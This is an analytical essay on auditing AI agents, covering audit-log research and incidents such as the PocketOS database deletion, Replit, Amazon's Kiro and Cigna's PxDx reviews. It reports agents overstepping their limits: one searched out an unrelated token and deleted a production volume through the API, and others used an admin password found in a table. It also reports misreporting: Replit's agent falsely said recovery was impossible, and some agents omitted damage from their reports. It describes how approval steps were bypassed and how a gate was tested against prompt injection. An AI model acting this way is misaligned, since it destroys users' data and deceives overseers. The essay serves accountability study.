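Action recoverability is measured in two separate parts: whether an action appears in the log, and how much of the necessary detail survives. Suppose an auditor needs four details about each refund, and the log lists every refund but gives only one of them, the order number. The log covers 100% of the actions but preserves only 25% of the details, so a company that only counted entries would think it was complete.

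Lifecycle coverage matters because the same final action can have different histories. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent got it right the first time or kept trying until something passed.

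They grade evidence integrity as 0 for records with no protection, 1 for append-only records, 2 for hash chains and 3 for signed records. The scale has no higher grade for copies held by outsiders, although these can expose a company that rewrites and re-signs its own log. Signing an old log also raises its grade, but as Nian and colleagues point out, the signature can't show that nobody changed the log before signing.

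They rate Aegis as directly supporting every condition except responsibility attribution, which it supports only in part. Aegis records the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of people and other agents that led to it. This leaves the problem of many hands, which now involves software as well as people. If one agent asks another to pay a refund, the record identifies the second agent and may omit the first.

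Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it reaches a minimum score on each condition, but they let each organisation set those minimums and offer no method for choosing them. Two companies could therefore both call their agents auditable while keeping very different records.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can reach one of three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and call it undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable whenever a field it requires is missing from all the relevant entries.

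Take a rule that a supervisor must approve every refund over $100 before payment. Checking it requires four fields:

F = {amount, payment time, approver, approval time}

Suppose the log has the first three but not the approval time. For R-1042 it contains $180, 11:47:32 and m.ortiz. Ortiz may have approved the refund two seconds before the payment, or the next day when somebody noticed that the approval was missing. The entry would be the same in both cases, so the result is ⊥.

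If the shop pays a thousand large refunds with this log, nobody can check any of them. One extra column for the missing time would have settled every case. Recording more events in the same format doesn't help, and later analysis can't recover a time that no system saved.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definitions. It is also slightly too strict. The original six-line trace of R-1042 omitted the amount, which the rule requires, but it showed an approval at 11:47:30 and a payment at 11:47:32, so the refund complied whether it was for $80 or $180. The missing amount would matter only if the shop had paid without prior approval. A company deciding what to log should therefore think first about the cases where something has gone wrong, because those need the most detail.

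If a log has no approval entry, the supervisor may never have approved the refund, or may have approved it by telephone. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a step that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A gate could go further and write "no approval" beside every payment it allows without one, so that reviewers wouldn't have to guess what a missing entry means.

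Aegis stores the gate's decision with each call, so an auditor can see, for example, that the gate allowed a refund. The auditor also needs the policy version to check whether that decision was right. Oathpost records the version along with the result of every rule.

This applies only to rules that software can test. Nian and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to disclose information that could identify a customer. Deciding whether an email broke this instruction takes judgement, as with the credit scores in the loan process, even if the log contains its full text.

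### What the test results show

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on speed, false alarms and attacks. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% of the delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. Few users would notice this, because a language model often takes one to 30 seconds to respond. These delays don't include the time a person takes to review a pending call.

It may not include the time to store the record either. Yuan and colleagues list the steps they timed, such as the trip to the gateway and the policy check, but don't mention writing the signed record. Calculating a hash is fast, and *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another gate, gives a time of 0.73 microseconds for each hash-chained record. Saving a record safely to a database took a median of 15.6 milliseconds in Shaw's tests, more than 20,000 times as long.

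Shaw found that this limited how many decisions Oathpost could make. On a laptop, it could handle about 58 a second for one customer organisation while keeping almost all delays under half a second. That would serve nearly 600 agents if each made a call every ten seconds, which is more than enough for most companies. A company with thousands of busy agents would need faster equipment or several chains.

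Aegis raised a false alarm on six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which also appears in one of the attack patterns. The rate in practice would depend on how often an agent makes such queries. If every call had a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, an agent that made 50 calls in a task would have about a 45% chance of at least one. Each false alarm stops useful work or gives a reviewer a harmless request to approve, and a reviewer who sees mostly harmless requests may start to approve them without looking.

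The gate also stopped all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues selected. The attacks came from seven categories, including harmful database commands, attempts to open sensitive files, and hidden instructions meant to mislead the model. They used documented techniques of the same kinds that the gate checks for, so the test mostly shows that it can detect attacks its designers expected. Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants could get through. The sample is also small. A gate that missed 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row.

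Nian and colleagues use a scan of six public agent projects to show that such gates are needed. A program called Agent Audit reported 617 security findings in these projects and rated 269 of them critical. Of the 617 findings, 64% concerned tools that accept the model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

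That is plausible, but a security flaw is not the same as a missing audit record, and some of the findings may not be flaws. Only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence category. When Nian and colleagues scanned a seventh project with a later version, an automatic filter classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the project deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. Since the 617 findings may also include many false alarms, the count can't be the conservative lower bound they call it. The six projects also include a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning research, which are weak evidence of how a bank builds its agents.

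*Auditable Agents* shares authors with Aegis, Agent Audit and the recovery method it presents. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent replication. They also acknowledge that they never ran a complete audit, which would mean trying to reach a verdict on all five conditions for one working system with known violations.

### Recovering responsibility when logs are missing

Even a good log can become separated from the action it describes. An agent's text may end up in an email or a report that doesn't identify which agent wrote it, and several companies may each hold part of the record. Nian and colleagues present a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing. As each agent generates text, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's choice of words. The shifts form a statistical pattern that an auditor with a register of the keys can use to estimate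 which agent wrote each passage.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the correct agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81–84%. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity score of 0.91–0.95.

In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution fell sharply to 22–24%, while other methods scored between 0% and 4%. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so the result looks no better than chance if the test counted simple guesses. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the test was stricter than that. Even so, 22–24% accuracy would be weak evidence for blaming a particular agent.

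The method works only if the company set it up before the agents wrote anything, and it identifies only which agent wrote a text. It might show that the customer-service agent wrote a letter promising a refund, but not who approved the payment, whether the payment complied with the rules or whether somebody later altered the records. Nian and colleagues didn't test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the pattern, which a person with something to hide would have reason to do.

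### Records of the model's whole life

An Aegis record begins when a model's output names a tool. By then, people have chosen the model, written its instructions and decided which customers it will serve. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that includes those decisions too. It covers the model's training data, selection, adjustment, testing and release, as well as later changes and any incidents.

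In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, who approved its release and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. The researchers would put it into one chronological, hash-chained log.

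The record includes human decisions as separate events. Each approval, waiver of a normal safeguard or formal statement about the data gets an entry with the name of the person responsible, the reason, the systems it covers and any conditions. The instructions given to the model also have version numbers, and each change has a named author. This would fill a gap in the CUGA FLO and coffee-shop records, which didn't show who had approved a policy or which version of a prompt was in use.

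Their format also allows checks like the one for refunds. A company could require an approval entry before every release, and software could then search the log for releases without one. As with refunds, the check works only if the entries include the right fields. If an approval entry doesn't identify the version it covers, it can't show that anyone approved the version that went live.

Several organisations usually share responsibility for a model, and a supplier may refuse to show customers its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier instead publish a signed reference containing the model's version and the hashes of the relevant files. If the supplier has to produce the files in a later investigation, an auditor can check them against the hashes. The bank can link its own log to the supplier's without seeing any confidential material.

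They built a small open-source library to show that this is feasible. It records training runs, releases and requests to the model, and lets managers enter approvals from a command line. They didn't test whether it would help auditors investigate a real complaint. They write that replaying the hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but it can rule out shortening only if an outsider has a copy of the latest hash. The log has hashes but no signatures, so anyone who can edit the whole file can rebuild the chain.

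Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A log can show that a change to the instructions came before a run of bad advice, but not that the change caused it. A busy system could produce millions of entries, many of them about customers or staff. Somebody has to decide who may read them and how long the company keeps them, and the log should record each time someone reads them.

Nian and colleagues object that the proposal tracks the model's life cycle more closely than an agent's actions. Its events include the start of a training run and the completion of a release, but not an agent's retries or its requests to other agents. The two kinds of record would work well together. If every Aegis entry included the number of the release that produced it, an auditor could trace a disputed $180 payment to the manager who approved the agent's instructions.

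No standard test exists for such a combined record. Wang and colleagues, whose survey separates what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion, reviewed 71 works and catalogued 25 benchmark entries. None of the benchmark entries evaluates the complete chain of evidence, tool calls, memory, safety and recovery from errors. Few of the works report protecting records against tampering. The survey may have missed some works because it chose them by following citations from 15 starting points.

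Part of the reason is that completeness is hard to measure, because missing entries aren't there to count. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that records everything and comparing a system's own log with that full record. Shaw's comparison of Oathpost's chain with the client's list of answers was similar, but it covered only the gate's decisions.

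## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database, which held live customer data, of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent sent its command straight to the service that hosted the database, where no gate like Aegis or approval step checked it. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

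The deletion involved four companies. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, whose maker, Anysphere, trades as Cursor. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. Railway hosted PocketOS's systems. News reports often confuse these companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls it Railway's editor. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent finds an Amazon Web Services key and then finds the backups separately. PocketOS and Railway disagree about much of what happened, but both describe a Railway credential and a single command, so Smith's account is almost certainly wrong.

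### What happened, step by step

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one volumeDelete request, and Railway's server checked the token and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

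The backups appeared to have been deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Railway restored everything within 30 minutes.

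Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, so the people who needed the data spent the weekend not knowing it still existed.

Several decision points could have interrupted this sequence:

| Step | Possible decision point | Who controlled it |
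|---|---|---|
| Task in staging | Run the agent where it can reach only test systems | PocketOS |
| Credential mismatch | Stop and ask a person | Cursor and PocketOS, through the agent's instructions |
| Token found | Keep tokens off the machine, or limit which files the agent can read | PocketOS and Cursor |
| Command sent | Hold the command for approval | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings |
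| Token accepted | Limit what the token permits | Railway, which designed the tokens, and PocketOS, which created this one |
| Volume deleted | Ask for confirmation, or delay the deletion | Railway |
| Backups unavailable | Keep a recent copy elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS |

PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offers narrower ones. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that its holder can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a token for one environment of one project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

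A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit only where the holder can act, not which actions the holder can take there. Only the logins for third-party apps have finer permissions. Crane needed to manage domains, presumably for the production site, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

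Agents in an experiment also used credentials that nobody had given them. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) restricted what agents could do and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Agents mostly did this after the database had refused a request, much as the agent at PocketOS searched for a token after hitting an obstacle. The models were far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the rates may not apply to it.

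### An instruction is not a control

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, and Cursor supplies its own. The agent later quoted one of these rules, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording does not cover deleting a Railway volume, although its purpose plainly extends to databases.

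Better wording would still not have made the instructions a control. The model receives them as text, along with the task, the error messages and the contents of any files it opens. They make some outputs less likely, but Railway's server receives only a token and a command. Abdelwahab confirms that the server handled the agent's request as it would one from an ordinary script.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that a prompt or written policy is not a boundary if the system can still carry out the forbidden action with the tools or credentials it has. By that test, PocketOS had asked the system to stay away from its database but had set no boundary around it.

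### The other route to the same action

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab described the function behind both, which deletes a volume at once unless the request specifies a delay.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The customer's post doesn't mention an AI agent, so this may have been human error.

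Cursor's approval step had gaps too. According to documentation from around the time of the incident, Cursor ran commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access by default, and asked for approval before running one outside it. But commands on a user's allowlist ran immediately outside the sandbox. The agent deleted the volume with curl, a common program for sending web requests that a developer might well put on such a list. Crane doesn't describe PocketOS's settings or say whether anyone clicked "approve", so it is unclear whether the approval step failed, was switched off or let the command through as designed.

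In more recent documentation, Cursor warns that its automatic review of commands "is not a security boundary" and that the agent can try another approach after a block. By default, Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the project without asking, so the agent may be able to read a forgotten token elsewhere on the machine.

An approval step inside the agent's software can only stop actions that the software recognises. If Cursor required a person's approval for every use of a "delete volume" tool, the agent could still send the same request with a curl command or a short script, and the software would have to recognise those too. All of these requests go to Railway's server, so a check there covers them even if nobody anticipated the method.

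After the incident, Railway (2026) announced in its list of changes for 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. The change makes a deletion reversible but doesn't require anyone to approve it, and it helps only if someone notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so PocketOS would have had plenty of time.

The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. An agent connected to the database itself could empty the tables one by one. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents the restricted permissions that database makers recommend, the agents lost no original records on two systems, but losses hardly changed on four others, where agents could still delete individual records. Automatic snapshots worked better than restricted permissions. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and it permanently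 lost no protected records in 432 trials.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps tokens off the user's machine. Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". That could be true only if the agent had no other access to Railway. With Crane's token still in its file, the agent could have bypassed the MCP server and called the API directly.

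### The apology and the server records

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as proof, "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent's apology is weak proof because the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that already assumed a mistake. Even the reasoning that a model writes before acting can omit what influenced it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions readers for the same reason. Parts of the apology can be checked, such as the rule it quotes and its statement that nobody had asked for a deletion, but no record can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging.

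Assuming that the companies kept the usual logs, three kinds of record could answer different questions:

| Question | The apology | Railway's server records | Cursor's record of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which volume disappeared, and when? | Unreliable | Yes | The request and reply only |
| Which token authorised it? | No | Yes | Yes, and the file it came from |
| Did an agent or a person send the command? | Only the agent's word | No, since anyone can use a token | Yes |
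| Did anyone approve it? | Only the agent's word | No | Yes, if Cursor logged approvals |
| Why did it happen? | One possible explanation | No | The events leading up to it |

Railway's records of what was attached to the volume would also show whether staging and production shared it, which the public accounts leave unclear. The apology suggests that the agent aimed at a staging volume that production may have shared, whereas Abdelwahab calls it a production volume. If the two environments shared storage, PocketOS's separation of test and live systems had failed before the agent did anything.

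Other agents may not report the damage they cause. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account from the agent in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damaging change.

### Four companies and no agreed culprit

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. His description attributes the agent and the token to PocketOS and the missing delay to Railway. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report contains no reply from either.

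Anthropic had published a warning of sorts in its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. The company noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operates a computer, but judged that this didn't affect the decision to release it. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during the company's internal use, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. But a line in a technical report does little to protect a car rental software company unless somebody turns it into a setting or a warning in the product.

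Crane says less about his own part. He created the token and left it where an agent could read it, although he writes that he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. PocketOS also had no recent backup that it could restore without Railway's help.

This is the problem of many hands, with companies in place of officials. Either a delay at Railway or keeping the token off the machine would have prevented the crisis, so each company can truthfully say that another could have stopped it. Railway probably had the strongest duty to act, since one change to its server protected every customer, including those unaware of the risk. It also had the clearest notice, from its own documentation and from customers like antjanlaban.

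Publicity sped up Railway's response to Crane and made the company explain itself. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway changed the API within days, though Cooper said the improvements were already under development. Antjanlaban, a customer without a large audience, could not get an explanation. Antjanlaban's thread received one reply before Railway's system closed it for inactivity, and nobody in it mentioned the disaster backups that, by Abdelwahab's account, Railway keeps for everyone.

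### Replit and Amazon's Kiro

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. By SaaStr's account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. This agent didn't need to find a token, because the test and live versions of the application shared one database.

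The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Replit's rollback function restored the data, and The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the service's introductory guide already described the function.

Replit's main fix dealt more with access than with wording. It began separating test databases from live ones, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the test database. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent can't change code, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin was also to receive compensation.

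The facts of the Amazon case are more disputed. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025. According to the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon confirms a disruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It attributes this to "user error", in the form of a misconfigured role that gave too much access.

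The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that the tool had its operator's permissions and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Calling the cause "user error, not AI error" doesn't absolve Amazon, which employed the engineer, built the tool and ran the permissions system.

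The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS, so the denial concerned which division was affected. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Without a record of who made the edit and why, outsiders can't tell whether it was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

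## Cigna's claim reviews and the human approval step

After its outage, Amazon began to require a second person's review before engineers could change live systems. Such a rule helps only if the reviewer examines what they are approving. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, a doctor signed every denial that a system called PxDx proposed, and over two months of 2022 the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

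The figure comes from internal documents that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum reported on in March 2023. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in those two months.

### How PxDx sorted claims

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". It was a rule-based matching system, not a language model, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade. A claim went through these steps:

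1. After treating a patient, a doctor or laboratory sent Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checked the pair against a list of the diagnoses that justified each procedure.
3. If the pair was on the list, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If it wasn't, the software passed the claim to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.
5. The medical director signed the denial, and Cigna sent the patient a letter.

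The dispute is about step 5. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, because it was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed his denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

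Cigna rejects this account. It says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims go through automatically. A provider can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. The patient has already had the treatment by then, and Cigna says that providers in its network shouldn't bill patients for the denied amount. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that this explanation made little sense because the company used to pay all of these claims.

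Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. A computer that checks bills against a list is running an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna is right that nothing in the system learned from data, but the approval problem doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.

Neither side has shown how many of the denials were wrong. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that the story omitted the diagnosis codes van Terheyden's physician had submitted, and notes that Medicare and many other insurers have similar coverage rules. If the code was unsuitable, the software applied Cigna's list correctly, but that would not show that a doctor had reviewed the claim, which is what patients thought was happening.

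Appeals couldn't reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined his medical record and found the test justified.

### The hours that a review takes

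At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. At five minutes each, they take 1.5 million minutes, or 25,000 hours. A doctor working 40 hours a week has roughly 320 hours in two months:

| Time per claim | Total time for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | About a third of one |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
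| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

Five minutes is only an illustration, and a simple claim might need less. But even 30 seconds, which is hardly enough to open a file and find the relevant page, is 25 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent. A company can easily add an approval step to a process diagram, but the review will only happen if it also provides the people and hours.

Conformance checking would have found nothing wrong at Cigna, because a doctor approved every denial before the letter went out. The problem shows in the counts and times in the record. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and the director who signed van Terheyden's letter had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor working full time on nothing else would have had about 9.5 seconds for each claim. Working around the clock for all 59 days would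 have allowed only 42 seconds per claim.

Time stamps allow a finer check. If one account records 50 approvals within 10 seconds, the reviewer spent an average of at most a fifth of a second on each, unless they read the files earlier. Ruling that out also requires a record of when the reviewer opened each file. The log for refund R-1042 didn't include this.

This evidence can prove that a reviewer didn't read a file, because the file was never opened. It can't prove that a reviewer read a file that stayed open for five minutes, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

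Cigna was already using the scorecards to track output. They became evidence for holding the company to account only when reporters saw them, because no patient, regulator or court could ask about them before then.

Cigna kept the reviews short to save money. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx at Cigna, explained that properly reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than the claim itself. Typically a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said a denial could cost up to a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid such claims until PxDx made them cheap to deny.

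In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one test for nerve damage to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review costing a few hundred dollars would have cancelled the saving, but Cigna could have chosen a shorter review. Five minutes of a doctor's time for each denial would have come to about 1,480 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job, although fetching the patients' records would have added to the cost.

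### Laws that require a clinician to decide

In California, only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule does not restrict approvals, so an insurer can let software pay any number of claims. It therefore requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, but it does not set a minimum review time or list what the clinician must read.

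Other states have similar requirements. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. State insurance commissioners and members of Congress also raised concerns, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which raises the same question of how much a person has to do.

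Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that PxDx had made the decision instead. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that nothing in the plans ruled out a process like PxDx, and that doctors made the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx.

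The court rejected that last argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plain language of the plans. The court reached that view even under the most lenient standard for judging an insurer's interpretation of its own plan. It also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California's clinician rule, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software.

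The court has not found that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way, because at this stage it has to accept the patients' factual allegations as true. It dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because the patients hadn't identified specific plan terms that entitled them to the money, but it let them try again.

Cigna also argued that federal law on employers' benefit plans overrides the California rule. The court disagreed, because federal law leaves room for states to regulate insurance. As a result, Californians can't give up the clinician's decision in exchange for a lower premium.

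The court also relied on records in another part of the ruling, which went in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence, so the court dismissed those three patients' claims about the system. Patients often cannot tell which process an insurer used to deny payment without the insurer's own records.

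Naming a system in a denial letter does little for a patient who doesn't know what the system does. Randall Rentsch's letters did mention PxDx, but he says he learned from ProPublica's article that Cigna was using the algorithm to review claims. By then, five years had passed since his last denial, and Cigna argued that he was too late to sue.

The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that the case was sharing witnesses with a similar one in Connecticut. Two named patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained in the case. Under the proposed timetable, they would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class, and arguments on that request would run until March 2027.

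### How often people catch a dangerous request

Cigna's doctors had little time for each claim, but developers who use coding agents approve nearly everything even though they can usually take as long as they like. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

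Many users also avoid being asked for approval. About half had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

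Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

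| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the classifier alone. A log of those sessions would still show human approval for every command that ran.

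Testers' attention also fell as they handled more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, some of the fall could reflect differences between testers who get through 50 requests quickly and those who don't.

People may do better in real work than in the test. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a customer's data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace most permission requests. Its figures for real use favor the classifier too, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action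 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Michigan's unemployment fraud system provides evidence from government decisions, with separate error rates for cases with and without staff involvement.

The classifier also made mistakes in Anthropic's earlier tests. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict that advice, because it measured how people typically review requests, not how well they can review them when they are careful.

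### Remedies for an empty approval

The most obvious remedy is to send people fewer cases, and riskier ones. Anthropic's data partly support this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan just to change the design, so the 39% shows that they were reading the plans, but not that they were catching dangers. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% also suggests that volume matters. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so a shorter queue would not be enough.

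PxDx already filtered claims before they reached a doctor. By Cigna's figures, the software settled 94% of the claims and passed on only those that might end in a denial, yet one doctor received 121,000 in two months. At five minutes each, that doctor could have reviewed 3,840 in that time, so Cigna would have had to remove 97% of the queue, for example by paying the cheapest claims as it used to, or hire many more doctors.

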